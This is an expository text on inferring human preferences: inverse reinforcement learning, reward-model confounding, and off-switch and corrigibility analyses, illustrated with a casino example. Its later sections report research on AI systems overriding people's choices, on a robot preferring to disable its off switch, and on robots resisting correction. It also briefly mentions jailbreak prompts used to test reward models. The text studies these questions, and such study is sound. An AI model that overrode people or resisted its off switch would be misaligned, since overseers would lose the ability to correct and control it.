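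A language model's first answer usually comes from the same prompt as its final one, so it should add little information. It can add more if someone has since shortened the prompt, or if the first answer came from a long calculation that the model can't repeat. The model may also lose track of something while it reasons. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to read a model's position in a grid world from its internal activity. They identified the exact square 34.8% of the time just before the model started reasoning, but only 13.1% of the time just before it acted. An action chosen without reasoning might therefore reflect the position better. However, the whole grid was still in the prompt, and reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its estimated beliefs and preferences. Intention-specific randomisation could show whether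 the first answer is worth keeping.

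## Inferring what people want from choices with hidden causes

A successful imitator does only as well as the demonstrator. To do better, or to act sensibly in situations the demonstrator never faced, a learner needs to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this from the demonstrator's choices, so it depends on a model of how people's goals lead to their choices.

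### What the gamblers seem to want

The usual model assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. If r(x) is how much a person values action x, then

P(x) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(a)), summed over every action a.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost never errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this *noisy rationality*. For two actions, the formula can be turned around to give values from choices:

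β × (r(M1) − r(M2)) = log (P(M1) / P(M2)).

In the first casino, half of the gamblers play each machine. The ratio of the two shares is 1, and its logarithm is 0, so a learner that sees only the choices will conclude that gamblers value the machines equally. Suppose the learner is also given each machine's average chance of paying out, and assumes that r(x) is w times the chance of winning on x, where w is how much gamblers care about winning. Both machines pay 30% of the time on average, so every value of w predicts an even split, and the learner can't tell whether gamblers love winning, hate it or don't care.

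If the learner can also see the drink, the lights and the full payout table, it infers that the gamblers want to lose. In every situation they play the machine that pays less, so with β = 1 a negative w fits their choices better than a positive one, and the more negative w is, the better it fits. If gamblers instead follow their usual lean only 80% of the time, the best fit is about −4.3. A system that acted on this inference would send each gambler to the machine they already lean towards, where they win 15% of the time. Without the extra information, the system would have no reason to prefer either machine, and gamblers it assigned at random would win 30% of the time.

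The extra information makes the result worse because the model assumes that the gamblers have it too, but they don't know that their drinking affects the payouts. If r(x) depended on the chance of winning that gamblers *believe* they have, and they believe the machines are equally good, we could again infer nothing about w from their choices.

### Goals, beliefs and biases

A choice depends on what the person wants, what they believe about the situation and how they get from the two to an action. The learner sees only the choice. All of these explanations predict exactly what the gamblers do:

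| Goal | Belief about the payouts | Way of choosing | Machine that serves the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | The machines are equal | Follows an unnoticed urge | The other one |
| Win | The reverse of the truth | Picks the best | The other one |
| Win | Correct | Picks the worst | The other one |
| Lose | Correct | Picks the best | The one they lean towards |
| Play a bright machine when drunk and a quiet one when sober | Any | Picks the best | The one they lean towards |

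An experimenter could rule out some of these explanations. If gamblers changed machines after being told the odds, it would be hard to argue that they had already known the odds and wanted to lose. It would still be possible, though, because they might want to lose and be confused by what they were told.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this escape is always available. They model a person's way of choosing as a *planner*, a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π. The learner observes π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any policy π when paired with the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Better data cannot help, because this is true even when the learner knows the policy perfectly.

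This limits what a learner can guarantee. Suppose it must choose a machine for somebody without knowing which one they want. Always choosing M1 might lead to the largest possible loss. Flipping a coin limits the expected loss to half of that, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for every policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the maximum.

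### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the learner's problem, even though "she wants coffee and knows where the café is" seems simpler than "she hates coffee and always does the opposite of what she wants". Scientists usually rely on this preference when they face the same sort of problem, which they do all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data.

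They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three strange explanations turn out to be very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs π.
- The person wants to do exactly what π does, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what π does, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

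The proof compares their lengths with that of the sensible explanation. Write K for the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a few more lines of code. Therefore

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

for every pair that fits, including the true one. In the other direction, a few lines of code turn π into any of the three strange pairs, so

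K(strange pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these show that the strange pairs are at most slightly longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann expect them to be shorter for real people. A sensible account of a person includes everything needed to predict their behaviour, and it takes extra code to identify which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. The sensible account also has a mirror image that is almost as short. Negating both the reward function and the planner turns a person who wants to win but makes certain mistakes into one who wants to lose and makes the opposite mistakes.

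The weak point of the argument is its constants. A preference for shorter programs usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. The constants depend on the programming language, and the true explanation could be the shortest in a language designed for that purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this but regard such languages as unreasonable. My conclusion is more cautious than their title. Simplicity gives no general reason to expect the true explanation to be the shortest, and anyone who designs a language in which it is has put their knowledge of people into the language.

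Their own remedy is to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's goals or planning that observing behaviour could not establish. They point out that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, and take this as a sign that humans already share such assumptions.

### Learning the bias from tasks with known goals

One reply is for the learner to study how people make mistakes in tasks where it knows their goals, then assume that they pursue unknown goals in the same way. Shah and colleagues (2019) explored this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an approach of this kind also relies on people being close to noisily rational.

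In the casino, a researcher could offer gamblers a large prize for winning, so there is no doubt about what they want. They would still play the worse machine, so the learner would correctly conclude that such choices don't show a wish to lose.

But the learner could easily draw the wrong lesson. The rules "gamblers who want to win pick the machine that pays less" and "gamblers follow the drink and the lights" both fit this casino perfectly. If the casino swapped the payouts of the two machines, gamblers would make the same choices and now play the better machine. A learner with the first rule would infer that these gamblers want to lose, while one with the second would know that it can't tell from their choices whether they want to win. To tell the rules apart, the learner would need training tasks that include casinos with different payouts. Even when the goals in training are known, a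 learner can still confuse a bias with the hidden cause behind it.

Getting the size of a bias slightly wrong can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose someone smokes on nine evenings out of ten. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, smoking appears to be worth 2.2 units (log 9) more to them than not smoking. If the learner knows that temptation adds 3 units to the apparent value of a cigarette, it will infer that the person would prefer not to smoke, by 0.8 units. If it puts the temptation at 2 units, it will infer a slight preference for smoking. Watching for another hundred evenings would make the 2.2 more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from desire and how much from temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that found that repeated mistakes of the same kind also distort the inferences of learners that assume noisy rationality.

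### Doing well without finding the goal

A learner may not need to know the exact goal if it can find a policy that does well for every goal the demonstrator might have. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a game. The learner chooses a policy π. An imaginary opponent then chooses the reward function R that makes π look worst compared with the demonstrator. The learner looks for

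min over π of max over R of (E[R] − E[R | do(π)]),

where E[R] is the demonstrator's average reward and R must come from a list that the designer considers possible. If the result is zero, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator for every reward on the list. If it is negative, the learner does better.

Whether a learner can safely do better than the demonstrator can depend on what it knows about the reward. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver intends to speed up every time but, because of operating errors, does so only 90% of the time. The reward is α times a distance measure that is 1 if the driver speeds up and 0 otherwise. If the learner knows that α is positive, it will speed up every time and earn α instead of the driver's average of 0.9α. If α might be negative, the only safe policy is to speed up exactly 90% of the time, as the driver does.

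The learner still doesn't find out what α is, and in richer cases it may be far from the best policy for the true reward. Suppose that a driver cares about some mixture of speed and comfort, each scored from 0 to 1, and that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1:

| Policy | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always drive fast | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Always drive smoothly | 0.4 | 0.8 |
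| Drive fast on 40% of trips, smoothly on the rest | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last policy wins the game, beating the demonstrator by 0.1 whatever the weights are, so we can't infer the weights from its success. If the driver cared only about speed, always driving fast would earn 0.9 instead of 0.6.

In another case, the learner does not need the demonstrations. Ruan and colleagues describe a driver who chooses at random and is right half the time, and a learner that is right every time. The learner assumes that the reward has the form αx + βz − γxz, where x is the action, z is the traffic situation (both 0 or 1), and α is positive but smaller than γ. (This β is just a coefficient.) Under any such reward, x = 1 is better when z = 0 and x = 0 is better when z = 1, so the learner can choose correctly from this assumption alone.

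*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives an example in which a learner can do well without knowing the goal. Only one of two answers is correct, and a demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. A learner that must give one answer needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to find out which is correct. A learner that may give both, and is judged by the better one, is always right without needing to know which one is correct.

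### Hidden causes in the game

To play the game, the learner must predict how policies other than the demonstrator's would turn out, and hidden causes can make those predictions wrong. In a second example from Ruan and colleagues, a driver hears other cars' horns, which drone footage doesn't record, and always responds correctly. Every action in the footage therefore has a perfect result, whatever the traffic. As in the casino, a standard algorithm wrongly concludes that the choice of action makes no difference. It learns a policy that earns 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

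Ruan and colleagues' solution builds on the graphical conditions for imitation. The learner uses only a set of observations that meets those conditions and includes no unnecessary ones. The second requirement is new. An unnecessary observation can be harmless for cloning, because a clone only has to reproduce what the demonstrator did. A learner that has to act differently from the demonstrator must predict the consequences, and Bareinboim and colleagues show that one extra observation can make this impossible with the available records, even though cloning with it would still work.

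In simulations, Ruan and colleagues' method did better than causal cloning, which performed only as well as the demonstrator. One test used real speeds and accelerations from motorway traffic, but the reward was simulated, and the learner was told that the reward always moved in the same direction as the variables it depended on. Such knowledge is plausible for some goals, such as arriving sooner, but somebody has to supply it. The monograph's own experiment is harder to interpret because the learner is told that the reward rises with two of five signals, yet the reward is defined as the exclusive-or of all five. Turning on one signal then raises the reward only if an even number of the others are on, so it isn't clear how accurate the extra knowledge was.

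*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses cases where the causal diagram is unavailable. It uses partial identification, which works with ranges instead of exact values, and presents two algorithms that are guaranteed to match the demonstrator.

The experiments with robots in mazes also show how little a learner needs to know about a demonstrator's goals to imitate them. Causal SQIL, one of the methods of Tagor and colleagues, uses an artificial reward that closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's second strange explanation, that the person wants to do exactly what they do. This reward was good enough for imitation, but as a theory of what the demonstrator wanted, it would be useless in a building with a different layout.

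### Combining the preferences of different people

Language models learn from another kind of choice. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two replies to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, then train the language model to write replies that score highly. The reward model usually assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

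This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is noisy rationality with two actions and β = 1. We can also read the gamblers' choices as comparisons between M1 and M2, in which case the reward model would give both machines the same score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study comparisons that depend on *hidden context*, which is anything the reward model can't see, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that the reward model then ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

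The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. For every reply a, the fitted scores satisfy

Σ P̂(a preferred to b) = Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over every other reply b,

where P̂ is the model's prediction and P is the actual frequency. Each reply's predicted average win rate must therefore equal its real one. In the model, a higher score always means a higher average win rate, so the reply with the highest real win rate gets the highest score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also penalise large scores, which doesn't change the ranking.)

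Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose that 60% of users have high incomes and rank three replies as essay tips, grant, loan. The other 40% have low incomes and rank them as grant, loan, essay tips. These are the average win rates:

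| Replies compared | Essay tips | Grant | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips and grant only | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| All three, if high-income users claim to prefer the loan to the grant | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With only two replies, the chatbot learns to give essay tips. Adding the loan puts the grant first, although nobody's preference between the grant and the essay tips has changed. Everybody prefers the grant to the loan, and those wins raise the grant's average. The last row shows that high-income users can reverse this by lying about a reply they don't care about. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in general have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

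None of these rankings accounts for how much the information matters to each group. Suppose essay tips are worth one unit more than the grant to a high-income student. The grant then has the higher average value if it is worth over 1.5 units more than the tips to a low-income student. But the comparisons would be identical whether that difference were 0.1 units or 100. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

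However, the learned ranking agrees with the average values if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. An annotator who is sometimes tired and careless is therefore much less of a problem than two groups of annotators who want different things.

### Detecting that something is missing

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each reply a probability distribution over possible scores. If annotators' judgements of a reply depend heavily on something hidden, the distribution for that reply should be wide. Developers can then measure how much of the total variation in scores the visible text explains.

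They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not indicate which instruction applied. The visible text explained 89% of the variation when the model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, 77% when it trained only on harmlessness comparisons, and 53% when it trained on both. A second version of the method gave lower numbers in the same order.

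They also gave the reward models pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful reply:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
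| Combined data, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined data, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The system makes fewer harmful choices when it judges each reply by the low end of its estimated range, because a reply that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide range. Estimating the range alone doesn't reduce harmful choices. Using the low end is a cautious way to handle disagreement, but it would work poorly for the Pell Grant, which also has a wide range because a minority badly needs it.

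The casino example shows another limit of the method. If there are only two options and people split evenly between them, the model gives both the same average score, and any width fits. The method therefore can't distinguish indifferent gamblers from gamblers with strong but opposite inclinations. It needs comparisons among many options, where strong and weak preferences produce different patterns.

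### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

Even if everybody agrees, a reward model can predict their choices well and still be wrong about what they want. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this with three simulated robots. A program compared pairs of recorded movements using a known reward function, so there was no doubt about the true goal. The researchers fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons and trained a robot to maximise it:

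| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In the recordings, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction nearly always brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Both rules give the same answer until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the learned reward keeps rising as the robot moves the spoon past the patient's head. Testing on similar recordings can't reveal the mistake, but a robot that searches for the highest reward will soon act on it.

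This is the same causal confusion as in the example of the driver's dashboard light, but about goals. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion and compares it with a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on that game may learn to run to the right, though its designers wanted it to fetch the coin.

In the experiment most relevant to hidden causes, the reward model received no information about the food, although the comparisons still depended on whether the food reached the patient's mouth. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same restricted inputs, so it didn't need information about the food to feed the patient. The reward model did need that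 information to infer why one movement was better than another, which shows that inferring a task's purpose can require variables that aren't needed to carry it out.

Modeling people's mistakes correctly wasn't enough either. One simulated user made random errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The reward model trained on this user's choices predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on the choices of a user who never erred, but the resulting robot was much worse. Across the experiments with noisy users, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy could produce a worse robot than one with 98.5%. Developers who select a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons may therefore choose the wrong one.

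Removing misleading inputs helped in some tasks, but not in feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon itself. In the itch-scratching task, neither more data nor a larger model solved the problem. Success improved greatly when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched, but adding such an input requires already knowing what the person cares about.

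### When the same people write the questions and judge the answers

Chatbot users often both write the prompts and judge the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show that this can introduce confounding in the original sense, because a hidden trait of the user affects both which replies they see and which they prefer. In their setup, the treatment is a prompt with its two replies, and the outcome is the user's preference. In their example, some users are medical experts and others are untrained. The experts ask more specialised questions, so they see more technical replies, and they also like technical replies better.

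Some invented numbers show the effect. Half of the users are experts. Experts ask a technical question 80% of the time and other users 20% of the time. Whatever the question, 90% of experts prefer a reply full of jargon, compared with 20% of other users. The comparisons will then show

- technical questions: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 76% prefer jargon;
- everyday questions: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 34% prefer jargon.

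A reward model will learn that technical questions call for jargon, even though the kind of question doesn't affect anyone's taste in this example. If the developers assigned questions at random, 55% of people would prefer jargon whether or not the question was technical.

If future users resemble the current ones and write their own questions, 76% is a better number to use than 55%, because it is exactly right for the average person who asks a technical question. It stops being right when the mix of users changes. Suppose the chatbot becomes popular and only 10% of its users are experts. Experts would then ask about 31% of technical questions, and only 42% of the people asking them would prefer jargon, but the reward model would still score jargon higher.

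Like a gambler's inclination, a self-written question is evidence about a hidden trait of the person, and assigning questions at random removes that evidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose recording the trait and learning preferences separately for experts and others. In the example, this gives 90% and 20%, which stay correct when the proportion of experts changes.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three conditions under which one can infer from observed preferences what people would prefer if somebody else had chosen the texts. The first is consistency, which also links recorded and intended actions. Here it requires the recorded preference to be the one the person would have for those texts. The second is that there are no hidden confounders. The third, *positivity*, requires every combination of prompt and replies to have some chance of appearing. Nobody could collect comparisons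 of all possible texts, so they assume that people's preferences depend on a limited number of features, such as topic, tone and length, and require only that every combination of features can appear.

Ordinary data can fail even this weaker test. Questions about work tend to get formal replies, so a reward model may be unable to distinguish liking the formality from merely accepting it as part of the subject. Collecting more conversations won't help if replies about work are always formal. Developers can break the link by writing informal replies to questions about work and asking people to compare them with the formal ones.

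## When conditioning on intentions helps or harms the learned objective

A learner that uses people's intentions can earn more reward and still serve them badly. Whether conditioning on intentions makes a learned objective more faithful depends on which of three questions one asks:

- Does the policy earn more of the recorded reward in the setting where the learner trained?
- Does it serve the person's actual goal, including anything the recorded reward leaves out?
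- Does it still work after people's inclinations change?

Published theorems answer only the first question. The casino calculations relevant to the other two are unpublished, but anyone can check them against the payout table of Bareinboim and colleagues.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that using intentions never lowers the best achievable average of the recorded reward. But a learner with little data can do worse by using them. Suppose two machines win 40% and 30% of the time whatever the gambler intends, and the learner has seen 100 random plays on each. It will pick the worse machine about 7% of the time. If it splits those plays evenly between two intentions, it has only 50 plays per machine for each intention, and it will pick the worse machine about 15% of the time. Splitting the data loses less than one win per 100 plays on average, and this loss disappears as data accumulate.

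### When inclinations change

An intention-conditioned reward depends on both the machines' payouts and which hidden states lead people to intend each action, so it can change even if every payout stays the same.

In the first casino, gamblers always lean towards the worse machine, and switching them wins 45% of the time. Suppose that a share q of gamblers come to lean the opposite way in every situation, towards the better machine. Switching now sends these gamblers to the worse machine, where they win 15% of the time. A policy of always switching therefore earns

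(1 − q) × 0.45 + q × 0.15 = 0.45 − 0.30q.

A coin flip earns 0.30 for any q because it ignores what gamblers want. Once more than half of them lean the new way, the learner would do better by flipping a coin than by using their intentions as before.

Retraining lets the learner choose again between switching, which earns 0.45 − 0.30q, and following the intention, which earns 0.15 + 0.30q:

| Share leaning the new way | Old policy | Retrained policy | Coin flip |
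|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 75% | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| 100% | 0.150 | 0.450 | 0.300 |

Retraining recovers the whole loss if every gambler has changed habits, and none of it if half have, because an even mixture of the old and new habits carries no information about the machines. If fewer than half have changed, retraining makes no difference, because a gambler's intended choice is less informative but switching away from it is still best. A learner that could tell the two kinds of gambler apart would earn 0.45 whatever share had changed.

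The policy itself may cause such a change. Gamblers who notice that the software always moves them to a better machine might learn to distrust their first urge and head for the other machine. The software would then move them back to the worse one.

Misreported intentions have the same effect. Suppose gamblers' inclinations haven't changed, but a share q of gamblers name the machine they don't want. The software sends them to the machine that attracts them, where they win 15% of the time, and the average is again 0.45 − 0.30q. Retraining also has the same results. To find out which change has occurred, the casino can let some gamblers play freely after they answer. Those whose inclinations have changed will play the machine they named, while those who misreported will play the other one.

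### A value that the records omit

So far the gamblers have wanted only to win. Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the human and the software share a reward, so their theorem doesn't cover whether the recorded reward is the right one.

Suppose a win is worth 1 to a gambler, and acting as they wished is worth c. Staying on the intended machine is then worth 0.15 + c, and switching is worth 0.45. Overriding the gambler is right only if

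c < 0.30.

Payout data cannot reveal c, because the machines pay the same whether c is 0 or 1. The gamblers' free choices don't reveal it either. The gamblers don't know the odds, so one who cares only about winning and one who cares a great deal about choosing will both follow their urge.

An experimenter could learn something about c by telling gamblers the odds and seeing who still stays, or by offering them different sums to switch. A gambler who understood the odds, believed them and stayed would have a c of at least 0.30. But a gambler who misunderstood the odds might also stay, so the experimenter would still have the usual trouble telling goals from mistakes.

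Another option is to measure gamblers' reported satisfaction instead of their wins. Intention-specific randomisation would then capture the value of getting the machine they wanted. It might still miss the value of deciding for oneself, because a gambler assigned to the intended machine by a coin flip hasn't chosen it.

Outside casinos, the recorded objective can omit almost anything a person values. A patient might refuse an operation to attend a wedding next week, while the hospital's records measure only survival. If past patients who refused did better with the operation, a learner that treats refusal purely as evidence about medical outcomes would override this patient's refusal too.

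### Overriding people or leaving the choice to them

Gamblers probably differ in how much they value their own choice. Suppose that c is 0.05 for 80% of them and 0.60 for the other 20%. These are the average values of three policies, counting both wins and the value of acting as one wished:

| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Let everybody follow their inclination | 0.31 |
| Switch everybody | 0.45 |
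| Explain the odds and let each gambler decide | 0.51 |

The last figure holds only if everyone understands the explanation and acts on it. If only a share f of the first group do, the value is 0.31 + 0.20f, which beats switching everybody only if f is above 0.70. Deference is therefore better than override only when enough people can use the information.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this choice in general. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching off, and let π(U) be the probability that the person allows it. The robot's incentive to wait is

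Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

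The result is weaker for people who make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's answers reflect their interests. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. If approval becomes less likely as the action gets better, as with the simulated physician whose advice should be reversed, the robot has no reason to defer.

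Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any belief and any pattern of errors. Five quantities settle the matter: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the person judges correctly in each case. In the hotel example, if Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

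0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 18 − 26e.

Rob should therefore ask as long as Alice is wrong less than 31% of the time. Neth also considers a more confident Rob, who thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should ask only if Alice is wrong less than about 1.2% of the time. The result is the same if the error comes from Rob mishearing Alice, a possibility Neth raises. A robot that is too sure of what people want will thus ignore almost anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that is too unsure is of little use.

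### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows how good the action is. In the casino, the gambler knows c and the software knows the odds, so neither alone can tell whether switching is right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot in this position should sometimes act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

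In their example, a user wants to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Operating system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

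If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Giving the user more information, or the assistant less, doesn't always make the assistant ask more often.

However, Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. This result supports explaining the odds to gamblers. Software that only asked "Shall I move you to the other machine?" would learn little, because a gambler who thinks the machines are equal will refuse whenever c is positive.

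A learner that observes intentions also has less reason to defer than the robot in the off-switch game. That robot can benefit from the person's knowledge only by letting the person decide, whereas a learner that follows the intention-conditioned criterion gets the information first and can still ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. A robot with another source of information about the objective may prefer to disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Recorded intentions can be such a source, so measuring them better may weaken the incentive to leave the decision to people.

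Other replies question whether real systems would meet the game's assumptions. Neth argues that an agent may not value learning about people's preferences, for example if it gives extra weight to the worst case and fears misleading evidence. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result assumes the system already aims at the person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), work by Carey shows that a robot with wrong prior beliefs about a person's values or rationality may resist correction even within this framework.

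The last objection fits the casino well, because counting only wins amounts to assuming that c is 0. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this kind of error by comparing a robot that obeys every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on its estimate. With a correct model, the second robot does at least as well, and better if the person makes mistakes. If its model omits features that the person cares about, it disobeys too often and can do worse than the obedient robot. If its model includes irrelevant features, it obeys too often, which does less harm.

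Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first orders (ten in their simulations) and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had estimated the person's preferences from that order alone. Unless it would have followed nearly all of them, no preferences in its model explain the person's behaviour, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and didn't hurt the others.

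In the casino, the test would work only for a model that assumes gamblers like winning and know the odds. Such a model can't explain an order to play the worse machine. A model that also allows for a wish to lose can explain every order, so it would pass. A failed test also wouldn't show whether the gamblers lack information or value something else. If they merely lack information, obeying them keeps their win rate at 15%.

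Some designers avoid relying on the robot's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) writes deference directly into the objective and proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes a middle course. A robot that suspects a mistake asks for confirmation, possibly several times, and then obeys as it has committed to do. This works well for slips, since a person who accidentally confirms a wrong order 20% of the time would do so three times in a row less than 1% of the time. It doesn't help a gambler who sincerely believes that the machines are equal, unless the software also explains the odds.

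Leaving people the final choice can also produce better decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an experiment in which people assessed candidates using an algorithm's recommendations, which they could reject. Recommendations designed to complement human judgement led to better decisions than either people or the algorithm made alone, but recommendations from the algorithm designed to decide best by itself did not.

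Override is therefore most justified when the recorded reward includes nearly everything the person cares about and the person lacks the time or ability to use an explanation, as with the toddler in the car. In the casino, the software should explain the odds first. This takes seconds, and the gamblers' responses provide some evidence about c, which payout data cannot provide.

### People who expect to be overruled

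Laurendeau and colleagues expect people to give unreliable answers when an algorithm keeps overruling them, and these answers can be deliberate. For example, gamblers who learn that the software always switches their choice can get the machine they want by naming the other one.

If everyone does this, gamblers are back to winning 15% of the time. When the software is retrained, it will learn that the machines they name now pay out 45% of the time, and it will start assigning those machines. Gamblers who notice will go back to telling the truth, the software will send them to the machines that attract them, and the win rate will return to 15%. This conflict is like matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The situation is stable only when the answers carry no information and the software might as well assign machines at random.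 The win rate is then 30%, so strategic reporting removes the whole benefit of asking.

Gamblers who want only to win and trust the software have no reason to lie. Gamblers with a small c also have no reason to lie once they know the odds. But if a gambler with a c of 0.05 wrongly believes the machines are equal, they will lie to keep a choice worth 0.05 and lose 0.30 in expected winnings. Explaining the odds therefore also makes the reports more reliable.

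Tennis line calls provide evidence that people change their decisions when a machine can correct them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compares tournaments with and without Hawk-Eye review, in which a camera system can overturn an umpire's call. After statistical adjustment, umpires initially called 42.8% of balls "in" without review and 49.0% with it. Review may simply have changed which mistake was worse, because a wrong "out" call stops the rally, while players can still challenge a wrong "in" call. The umpires need not have been acting strategically as the gamblers were. Even so, a system that learned what an "in" call means from matches without review would misinterpret calls made with it.

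A small change to the randomisation can give people in an experiment a reason to answer truthfully. When both machines have equal odds, a gambler's answer has no effect, so the gambler has no reason to lie but also no reason to think about the answer. If the experimenter instead assigns the named machine 60% of the time, gamblers are more likely to get the machine they want if they name it. The averages for each combination of named and assigned machine remain valid, because the assignment is still random among people who gave the same answer.

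### Practical checks

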